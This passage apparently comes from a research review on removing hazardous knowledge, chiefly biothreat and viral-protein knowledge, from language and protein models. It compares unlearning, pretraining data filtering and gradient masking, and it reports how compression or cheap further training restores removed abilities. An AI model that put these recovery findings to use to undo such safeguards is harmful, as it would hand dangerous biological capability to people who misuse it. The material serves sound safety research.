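Compression also restores some of the score, as it did for TOFU's invented authors. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied six unlearning methods to a Llama model and then compressed its weights to 4 bits. Where gradient ascent had removed a meaningful amount of hazardous biology, compression raised accuracy by a few points. Most methods whose effects survived compression had barely changed the model, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on average. At stronger settings, these methods lowered accuracy to the level of guessing, but general knowledge collapsed as well.

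Sadhu and colleagues trace both failures to the limit on collateral loss. If a method changes n weights by an amount δ each, the loss on retain text rises by roughly ½nFδ², where F measures how sensitive that text is to an average weight. A developer who tolerates a rise of at most ε therefore needs

δ ≤ √(2ε / nF)

For n = 8 billion, ε = 0.02 and F = 1, each weight can move by only about 0.000002. The closest 4-bit values are about 0.0008 apart, some 380 times as far, so rounding cancels nearly every change. Entanglement could affect F, since retain text should be more sensitive to weights that it shares with the forget set. But Sadhu and colleagues used a rough value of F and did not compare subjects, so the formula doesn't show that biology is harder to remove than any other subject. Their method changes about 3% of the weights and enlarges each small change until it survives rounding.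 Compression then lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by another four points, and general knowledge stayed within three points of the original.

### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model stays ignorant of material longer when it never learns it than when the knowledge is removed after training. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens, and varied the training text.

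Their filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on biothreat-related topics. About 92% of the candidate training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The second stage is a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, that separates hazardous material from ordinary biology that uses the same words. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

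The researchers preferred removing too much text to removing too little. For the first 500 billion tokens, they skipped the classifier and discarded the 8.4% of documents that the word list flagged. The last 50 billion tokens contained more specialised text. For one model, they filtered these with the word list alone, which removed 9.4% of documents. For another, they used both the word list and the classifier, which removed 5.0%.

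To deal with the longest-answer problem, O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter tests. One keeps only the 868 biology questions that three other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models scored lower on it than the unfiltered model, but applying circuit breakers to the unfiltered model after training lowered its score slightly more than filtering did. The other test shows the model no choices and scores the probability of each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

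Before further training, filtering and unlearning look about equally good. The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the models protected by circuit breakers. Earlier safeguards of this kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

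Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles gave an even clearer result. The circuit-breaker models quickly regained their scores on the hazardous questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the articles did not teach the filtered models the hazardous knowledge, the knowledge that returned in the circuit-breaker models must have been in their weights already.

Ten thousand steps is still not much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the scarcer resource, because assembling it takes money and expert work. Genuinely dangerous text would be harder to assemble than their proxy, though they have not measured how much harder.

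Filtering also leaves the ability to read intact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers made models worse at using the supplied text, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text together. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore handle the very material that it never learned. (In that case, as the researchers note, the user could also search without the model.)

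The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had another model rewrite biothreat papers to be wrong, then added these versions to the training data. This gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text, even when false, helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

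### How much to filter

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with and one without the documents a classifier flagged. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. They describe this as a 33% reduction because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. That model was so close to guessing that it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would work on a stronger one.

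Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Harmful documents were also hard to separate from harmless ones. In a test, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised harmful documents better than the other classifiers. But when the researchers added it as a second check, the model trained on filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. The test documents were synthetic and may differ from real training text. Chen and colleagues left resistance to further training for future work.

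Companies publish few such experiments. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. But OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model.

Discarding whole documents loses useful text when the unwanted material fills only a few sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. They used a classifier to identify medical tokens, then either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens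 or did that and also replaced them with a placeholder.

At any given loss on medical text, filtering tokens did less damage to biology knowledge than filtering documents. This suggests that medicine and biology seem entangled partly because authors write about both in the same document. Token filtering can separate passages that a document filter must keep or discard together.

Rathi and Radford measure a filter's strength by how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, this ratio was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. These models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their answers to consumers' health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct. Multiple-choice tests showed no noticeable loss on retained subjects. They also report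 that filtering was ten times as robust to further training as a leading unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, with the slowdown increasing at every size they tried. But their largest model is tiny by current standards. A model that reasons much better might derive the missing facts from the general biology it still knows, which could make filtering less effective.

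### Suppression during training

Some hazardous text can slip through a filter, and a model could also generalise from related facts left in the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore combined filtering with active suppression. They trained on data with medical documents filtered out, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each finished model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

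The table shows their largest models, which have about a billion weights. The first two columns of figures give the increase in loss on correct answers to test questions, compared with the unfiltered model.

| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
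| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to both medical and biology knowledge, but its effect wore off almost as quickly as that of document filtering alone. Suppression during training did about half as much damage to biology as RMU and lasted fourteen times as long. Neither the initial drop in medical ability nor the collateral loss predicted how long a removal would last.

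Collateral loss depended even more on how the training program handled its running averages of past gradients, which it uses to decide how far to move each weight. In a model with 113 million weights, Glarou and Jaggi compared keeping separate averages for learning and suppression with sharing one set, using the same subject, documents and suppression objective in both runs. The loss on biology text rose by 0.57 with separate averages and by 25.60 with shared averages, which brought no gain in durability.

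Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began. They suggest that early in training a model has not yet developed distinct representations for medicine, so gradient ascent disrupts features shared with other subjects. They did not examine the representations themselves, and their results only partly support this explanation, which relies on forget–retain overlap. Medical knowledge was harder to regain when suppression started 60% of the way through training than when it ran from the beginning. But the later start also did more damage to biology at all three model sizes they compared, whereas the explanation predicts less.

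The gain from suppression is large only in relative terms. About two million tokens of medical papers, equal to 0.01% of the model's training data, undid it. Document filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still resistant after 300 million.

The two studies differ in subject, model size and amount of training, but the difference in what they measured probably matters most. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, and Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. A model can get better at predicting that text by picking up its vocabulary and style, long before it has learned much medicine. The choice of measure may also explain why durability under document filtering fell slightly in *DETER*, from 0.13 million tokens in the smallest model to 0.10 million in the largest, whereas the slowdown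 that Rathi and Radford measured grew with model size.

### One subject, very different durability

In *Deep Ignorance*, resistance to further training differs more than tenfold even though the subject is the same. Facts about viruses are linked in the same ways, and can be derived from one another by the same inferences, whether a developer filters them from the training data or unlearns them after training. Connectedness and derivability therefore can't explain the difference.

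Forget–retain overlap is harder to rule out because it is a property of the network, and a filtered network differs from an unfiltered one. The mathematics experiment helps because all six unlearned models started from the same Llama 3 and so had the same initial overlap. Even excluding GradDiff, their scores on the hazardous questions rose by 5 to 41 points. The initial overlap can't explain that range either, so the method must matter, as it did for the aeroplane photographs.

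Overlap may instead limit how durable a developer can make the removal without damaging other knowledge. Of those five models, IDK-AP regained the least and had the lowest general knowledge before the mathematics training, while plain RMU regained the most and had kept much more general knowledge. But adding ILU to RMU cut the return from 41 points to 24 and left general knowledge slightly higher before the mathematics training. Even if there is a trade-off, then, removal with RMU could be made more durable without losing general knowledge.

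The biology column of the *DETER* table shows that filtering out medical documents also made the model worse at biology, presumably because those documents teach biology too. Filtering never alters a finished network, so it can't have caused this loss by changing weights that medicine and biology share. Better unlearning methods can't avoid this part of the loss, since a model retrained without the documents would have it too.

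## Viral proteins: filtering that works but does not last

Some AI models learn biology from protein and DNA sequences instead of text. They are much smaller than the leading chatbots, and developers usually publish their weights, so anyone can train them further. Some developers have left viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard. They have sometimes used this filtering to justify releasing the weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from the institute and elsewhere, tested the safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They found that filtering made models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins, but that undoing it cost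 less than $80.

### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are twenty standard kinds, so biologists can write the chain as a string of letters. Training hides some of the letters in each string, and the model learns to predict them from the others. To test a model on a protein with n letters, Maiwald and colleagues hid one letter at a time and computed the average loss,

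L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all the other letters)

A model that gave all twenty amino acids the same probability would have a loss of log 20, or about 3.0. A loss of 1.05 corresponds to choosing evenly among about three amino acids.

A model that predicts amino acids well has usually learned something about how proteins work, because evolution weeds out proteins that fail. Two of the three tests in the study measure this. In one, the model ranks mutations by how probable it makes the new amino acid compared with the original, and researchers correlate the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the other, a simple classifier uses the model's attention patterns to predict which amino acids that are far apart along the chain touch when the protein folds.

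### Evo 2 and the missing control

Earlier tests of filtering used Evo 2, a DNA model that predicts the next letter of a genome. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that its developers trained it on 9 trillion DNA letters but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model did poorly on human viruses, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* attributes this to the missing sequences.

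Further training partly made up for the exclusion. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on harmful human viruses. It then predicted unseen viral sequences better than a version trained on viruses of bacteria. On one test of an ability relevant to misuse, it scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that less than an hour of further training on one processor brought predictions for an excluded kind of virus to about the same level as those for harmless sequences.

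None of these experiments tested a version of Evo 2 trained on data that included the viral genomes, so nobody knows how much ability the filter removed or what share of it the further training restored. Some of the weakness might have come from viral genomes being hard to predict.

Wei and colleagues also argue that filtering never removed some of the knowledge. Without further training of Evo 2 itself, a probe of its activations predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM-2, an unfiltered model, did. With a correlation of only about 0.2, the result shows that Evo 2 could derive a little about excluded viruses from other genomes. It doesn't show how much Evo 2 would have known without the filter, because ESM-2 learns from proteins instead of DNA and, as Maiwald and colleagues note, is relatively poor at viral proteins.

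### What filtering removed

Maiwald and colleagues ran the missing control for proteins. They trained models of the ESM-2 design from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The two models of each size got the same amount of training, so the unfiltered one shows what the filtered one would have learned without filtering.

The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins, which made up 0.88% of the training sequences. A wider filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, bringing the total removed to 4.8%. The third column shows the additional loss from the wider filter.

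| Weights | Added loss on viral proteins | Further loss from removing lookalikes | Change in mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | less than 0.001 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

An added loss of 0.173 means the filtered model's probability for the right amino acid was about 16% lower, on a geometric average. The fall in mutation correlation was statistically significant only in the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins worsened by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

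Filtering barely affected performance on non-viral proteins. Loss on them changed by at most 0.008 at any model size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models. Filtering separated viral from non-viral proteins more cleanly than it separated medicine from biology in text.

The filter's effect grew with model size because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins than filtered ones did. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the correlation for viral mutations by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical. Rathi and Radford had found the same pattern in text models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training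 stopped, so longer training would probably have made the filter look more effective.

The lookalike column measures something close to derivability. A 3-billion-weight model that has never seen a viral protein can still predict some of its letters from non-viral relatives, and also removing those relatives increases the loss by half. The smallest models lost almost nothing more, presumably because they could make little use of the relatives.

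### A loss concentrated in one family

An average over all viruses is a poor summary of the filter's effect, so the next table breaks down the added loss at 650 million weights into five non-overlapping groups. "Pathogens of concern" are human-infecting viruses on government biosecurity lists.

| Group | Added loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% |
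| Viruses of other eukaryotes | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Other human-infecting viruses | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern, except influenza A | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

Retroviruses dominate the group that filtering damaged most. In the 3-billion-weight model, they accounted for about 77.5% of the total damage among families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered model also predicted retroviruses better than any other family, with a loss of 1.05 against 1.64 for the next best. Across families in the two largest models, filtering tended to do more damage where the unfiltered model predicted better.

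The mutation test gave a similar result. The correlation fell by 0.342 on six sets of retrovirus measurements, but Maiwald and colleagues could not be confident of a fall for any other family. The filter made little measurable difference for several of the viruses that a developer might most want to exclude, because the models had not learned much about them even without filtering.

When Maiwald and colleagues used narrower filters to remove only some viral families from the training data of the 650-million-weight model, its performance fell mostly on those families. The model had learned about each family largely from that family's own sequences, with some help from closely similar ones. This is encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on particular viruses, because a model would not easily make up for the missing data by learning from other families.

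### What it cost to restore

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the removed families. They counted a model as recovered once its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the cost of the computing needed for recovery, at the study's rate of $4 per hour for one H100 processor.

| Weights | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting mutation effects |
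|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–24 |

The ranges exist because the researchers seldom tested each model during training. The costs don't include the work of collecting suitable data. Recovery was nearly complete, although performance on a few sets of mutation measurements stayed below that of the unfiltered model.

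The researchers had expected larger models to need less data because they learn more from each step. Larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, and this outweighed the faster learning. However, larger gaps did not always cost more to close. In the model with 650 million weights, performance had fallen most on the group containing most of the retroviruses, but it had already recovered by the first test, for at most $2. Performance on viruses of bacteria had fallen far less, but recovery took the full $14 to $15. One possible reason is that retrovirus proteins follow regular patterns, which would make them easy to predict and quick to learn, and would also make performance on them fall further when they are left out. That would fit the unfiltered model's low loss, but nobody has tested it.

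Relearning viral proteins also made the 650-million-weight models slightly worse on non-viral ones. By the time they had recovered on viral proteins, their loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026, more than filtering had changed it. This increase is small compared with the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that the training closed, but it suggests that the models use some of the same weights for both kinds of protein, even though learning about one had hardly depended on data about the other. A clean result from filtering therefore can't establish that forget–retain overlap in the network is low.

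Maiwald and colleagues also trained the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral mutations, and gave the unfiltered model the same training as a control. The filtered model's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the distance to the unfiltered model's starting point. But the unfiltered model improved too, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091, about a fifth. Most of the filtered model's rise therefore came from getting better at the task in general.

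### Did filtering last longer in text?

AISI calls filtering in protein models effective and selective but "not necessarily durable", whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered text models resisted about 300 million tokens of further training. The difference mostly disappears when that training is measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run on the 6.9-billion-weight text model would cost about $50, which is within the range for their largest protein model. The text models were still resisting at the end of that run, so restoring the filtered knowledge may cost more than $50. The largest protein model needed more tokens than that run used, around a billion, to recover on sequence prediction, but the counts are hard to compare because a protein token is an amino acid and a text token is a piece of a word.

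The two studies judged durability differently. O'Brien and colleagues called filtering durable compared with circuit breakers. Maiwald and colleagues had no such comparison because they did not unlearn any protein model, so they asked whether an attacker would have the resources to undo the filter. A safeguard can easily be more durable than another method and still be within an attacker's means to undo.

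In text, how long filtering lasts also depends on the type of filter. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models further on medical text, the model whose training data had been filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as one unlearned with RMU. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as many. Removing whole proteins is more like removing whole documents, so the fairest comparison is with document filtering, the less durable type.

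Rathi and Radford's results also appear to conflict with the protein study on model size. Larger text models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while larger protein models needed a larger share. The two teams chose the amount of original training differently, which may explain some or all of the conflict. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, so a smaller share could still be more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount, so a larger share always meant more tokens.

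If a real difference in durability remains, shared rules could explain it. All proteins are made from the same amino acids and fold under the same physics, so a model that knows millions of non-viral proteins may need only a few details to handle viral ones. A text model that lacks a fact about a virus has no comparable set of rules for working it out. This is conjecture, and the protein study supports it only in part. The lookalike result shows that viral and non-viral proteins have something in common that models can use. But the damage from narrow filters stayed within the removed families, which suggests that much of the missing knowledge was specific to those families.

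The retraining data and the tests may matter more. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on the same families they tested and on largely the same task, predicting hidden letters. O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs with questions whose answers may not have been in the further training text. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of model on similar tests, so this too is conjecture.

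Among protein models, the cost of recovery rose with each increase in size from 150 million to 3 billion weights, which directly supports an effect of size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But size can't explain why a text model with 6.9 billion weights would cost about as much to retrain as a protein model less than half as large.

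### Easy to separate, quick to learn

Viral proteins are a nearly ideal case for removal, because a developer can leave them out of the training data and lose almost nothing else. The entanglement explanation predicts that such knowledge should also be slow to return, but restoring it cost only about as much as a restaurant meal.

However, the prediction is about knowledge left in the weights. A filtered model has none about viral proteins, so everything it gains on them is new learning. The $47 to $79 is therefore the cost of teaching the subject to a model that already knows other proteins. A perfect unlearning method would produce the same model, so it could not make relearning more expensive. How easy a subject is to learn thus limits how long its removal can last, and low entanglement with the retain set does not raise that limit.

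## Wikipedia models with biology separated to different degrees

The protein study compared models trained on different data, so Maiwald and colleagues could only infer how much viral and non-viral knowledge overlapped inside a network. Other studies of entanglement have a similar problem. An unlearning experiment combines a model, some data and an unlearning method, and Wybitul and colleagues point out that earlier work always kept the model fixed and varied either the data or the method. Zhao and colleagues varied the data, so differences in overlap came with differences in memorisation. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, varied the method by adding a term that moves the embeddings of forget examples away from those of retain examples. If such a method does less damage, the reason may be the lower overlap or some other effect of the added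 term.

Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods fixed while varying how much biology overlapped with other subjects in six language models. They trained all six on the same Wikipedia articles, then unlearned biology from each. This is the most direct test so far of the prediction that removing knowledge does more collateral damage when it is more entangled with other knowledge.

### Giving biology its own weights

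In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, lets the developer decide which texts may change which weights. In one experiment, the researchers confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to one of the activations that pass between its layers. The same activation also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had trained the model on those words normally. This effect, which they call absorption, means that a developer doesn't have to label every relevant text.

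The six models use a later version called selective gradient masking, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In every layer, the developer reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward slots for biology. Training then treats text in three ways:

| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All | Biology weights only |
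| A random 10% of other text | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| The other 90% | All | All |

For a biology article with loss ℓ and step size η, the update in its simplest form is

θ_bio ← θ_bio − η ∂ℓ/∂θ_bio, with θ_other unchanged

where θ_bio is the reserved weights and θ_other is the rest. A sentence about enzymes still needs English grammar, so the model uses all its weights to predict it, but only the biology weights learn from it. For the random 10% of other text, training sets the biology weights to zero, which teaches the remaining weights to work without them.

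In the last row of the table, some biology reaches the general weights, since an article about medicine may well explain how cells divide. Absorption limits how much does, an effect that Shilov and colleagues measured in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with some weights reserved for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, and deleted the Spanish weights after training. The model then predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

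### Six models and three measures

Each of the six models has 254 million weights and was trained on about 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them from biology articles. The models were meant to differ only in the share of training steps that used masking, which was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Masking always came last, so the 20% model trained normally for the first four-fifths of its steps. Wybitul and colleagues chose this order because masking a random 20% of steps would have separated biology a good deal through absorption. They kept the biology weights after training because they wanted masking to change only the overlap.

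To check the separation, the researchers ran test passages through each model, averaged the final-layer activations over each passage and scaled the result to length 1, which gave one point per passage. They then compared the clouds of points for different subjects using three measures. Zhao and colleagues had used two of these, the entanglement score and maximum mean discrepancy, on images. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto a random line, pairs the points in order along it and averages the squared gaps. If one cloud lands at 0 and 2 and the other at 3 and 5, the pairs are (0, 3) and (2, 5), and the average squared gap is (9 + 9)/2 = 9. Repeating this over 512 random lines gives the final figure.

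All three measures showed biology moving away from the other subjects as masking increased. Most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to evenly spaced steps. General subjects also moved away from medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although masking had treated all of these alike. That shift was a quarter to a third the size of the one between biology and general subjects. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused it, because articles on the related subjects contain unlabelled biology.

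### Damage at equal forgetting

The researchers compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4 from its own starting value. By then, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct next tokens had fallen by about a third.

They used three unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while also training on general text. Weight-divergence regularisation trains on general text while rewarding distance from the original weights. The third method was RMU. None of the methods trained on medicine, chemistry or environmental science, so the last column shows damage to related subjects that they didn't directly protect.

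| Method | Damage to general subjects in the most separated models, compared with the unmasked model | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight-divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, error bars overlap | Same order, error bars overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The results from weighted gradient ascent most strongly support the entanglement explanation. The unmasked model was damaged the most at every level of forgetting, and the other models fell into the same two groups as in the separation measures. Lower overlap also reduced the damage to related subjects, where a developer should expect the most damage, as with virology after the removal of hazardous biology.

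Weight-divergence regularisation uses no biology text. It weakens biology knowledge only because it disturbs the whole network and then repairs general knowledge. Storing biology in separate weights may therefore help this method little, which could explain the small effect, though nobody has tested this.

RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to general subjects as weight-divergence regularisation, so its fourfold difference is a ratio between two very small numbers. The 20% model did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, although the separation measures put it with the least separated. RMU changes only layers 5 to 7, whereas the researchers measured separation at the final layer, so the measures may not reflect the overlap that matters for this method. The result could also come from chance variation in training. Wybitul and colleagues repeated each unlearning run five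 times but trained only one model at each level of masking, so their error bars don't include differences between training runs.

### What else masking changes

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may alter more than entanglement. It probably also affects how well the models learn biology in the first place. Shilov and colleagues found that a fully masked model, before they deleted anything from it, predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model does after 15% of the training computation. The 100% model in the later study used the same settings, so it probably had much less biology to remove. Krishnan and colleagues had found that facts a model has seen less often are easier to remove, and weak learning could make removal easier in a similar way. Measuring each model from its own starting loss doesn't solve this, because raising the loss by 0.4 may be a different task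 for a model that has learned little biology.

Masking also concentrates biology in a small, fixed part of the network, so the separated models differ from the unmasked one in where the knowledge is stored as well as in how much it overlaps with other knowledge. The unlearning methods were given no information about which weights were reserved for biology, but gradient ascent might still have changed those weights most, because they were trained on biology text.

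The models are also tiny by current standards, and the researchers tried to remove only biology. The result is evidence that overlap causes collateral loss, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a commercial model or for a subject such as computer security. Wybitul and colleagues also did not retrain the models after unlearning, so they did not test whether less entangled knowledge returns more slowly.

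### Deleting the biology weights

Shilov and colleagues did test relearning, but after a different kind of removal. They masked throughout training and then ablated a part chosen in advance by setting the biology weights to zero. They then trained all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. For comparison, they gave the same retraining to an ordinary model that had undergone RMU unlearning and to two models trained on filtered data.

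The table also shows the harm to other knowledge as a compute penalty, which is the share of an ordinary model's training computation that it could skip and still match the altered model. A negative penalty means the altered model was better than the ordinary one.

| Model | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Penalty, related subjects | Penalty, general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 13 million | Not given | Not given |
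| Biology filtered out | 85 million | 7% | −10% |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 92 million | 67% | −15% |
| Masked, biology weights deleted | 92 million | 38% | 5% |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. Restoring the subject took about a tenth of that amount after RMU and two-thirds after deletion. The masked model was trained on all of the biology articles but relearned the subject no faster than the filtered models, so deletion seems to have erased most of the biology it had learned.

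The masked model was slightly worse on general subjects, and a generally weaker model might also relearn slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the one with only biology filtered out. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which the researchers take as a sign that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

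Deleting the biology weights damaged the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science more than leaving out the biology articles did. This may be partly because the biology weights had absorbed material from articles on those subjects, which was then deleted with them. When the researchers loosened the masking so that biology text could update some of the shared weights, the model learned biology much better, with a penalty of 30% before deletion instead of 85%. But deletion then removed less of the subject, leaving a penalty on biology of 88%, compared with 99% under full masking.

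Neither study shows whether the approach works in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design in models with up to 5 billion weights. It adds a small module to each feed-forward layer for every sensitive subject. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's modules but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the modules then removes the model's knowledge of the subject. In a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, deletion came close to filtering the training data, both in the knowledge it removed and in the knowledge it kept.

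That removal also held up after further training on about half a million tokens of the deleted subject, while a model that had unlearned the subject after training recovered it almost completely. Half a million tokens is a mild test compared with the 92 million that Shilov and colleagues needed, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

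### Whether it helps to know where knowledge sits

Most finished models have no reserved weights, so some unlearning methods first search for the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and change only those. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether this would help even if the search were perfect. They fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion weights, on TOFU's retained authors. They then picked a random 10% of the value vectors in the feed-forward layers, the vᵢ that each slot adds to the output, and taught the models the forget authors by changing only those vectors. They unlearned the forget authors twice, once by changing the same vectors and once with a different random 10%.

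The right vectors were no better than the wrong ones. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, no difference came close to statistical significance. With NPO on the Llama model, for example, one of these measures was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Three existing search methods did slightly worse than choosing vectors at random.

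A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is a + b, and training on a fact raises a from 0 to 3 while b stays at 0. Setting a back to 0 removes the fact from the output, but so does setting b to −3. In the second case, a still encodes the fact, and any later training that moves b towards 0 will bring the fact back into the output. Lee, Hwang and colleagues scored the models' outputs, which can't distinguish the two cases. Knowing where a fact is stored might therefore still affect how long its removal lasts.

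Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They changed which sport a model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, in three models with seven to nine billion weights each. They suspected that choosing what to edit by tracing which parts of a model most affect its final answer finds the parts that state a fact instead of the parts that look it up. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

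They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half, as Deeb and Roger had done with unrelated facts. Up to 63% of the original answers returned after edits chosen by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes supported the explanation, because they could still recover nearly every athlete's true sport from the early layers after the edits chosen by tracing.

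However, the relearning result comes from a single task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player at once, the answers for half of the players revealed the answer for the rest. On a second collection of facts, retraining restored almost nothing, whichever parts of the model they had edited. They also replaced each answer with a false one, which isn't quite the same as removing it.

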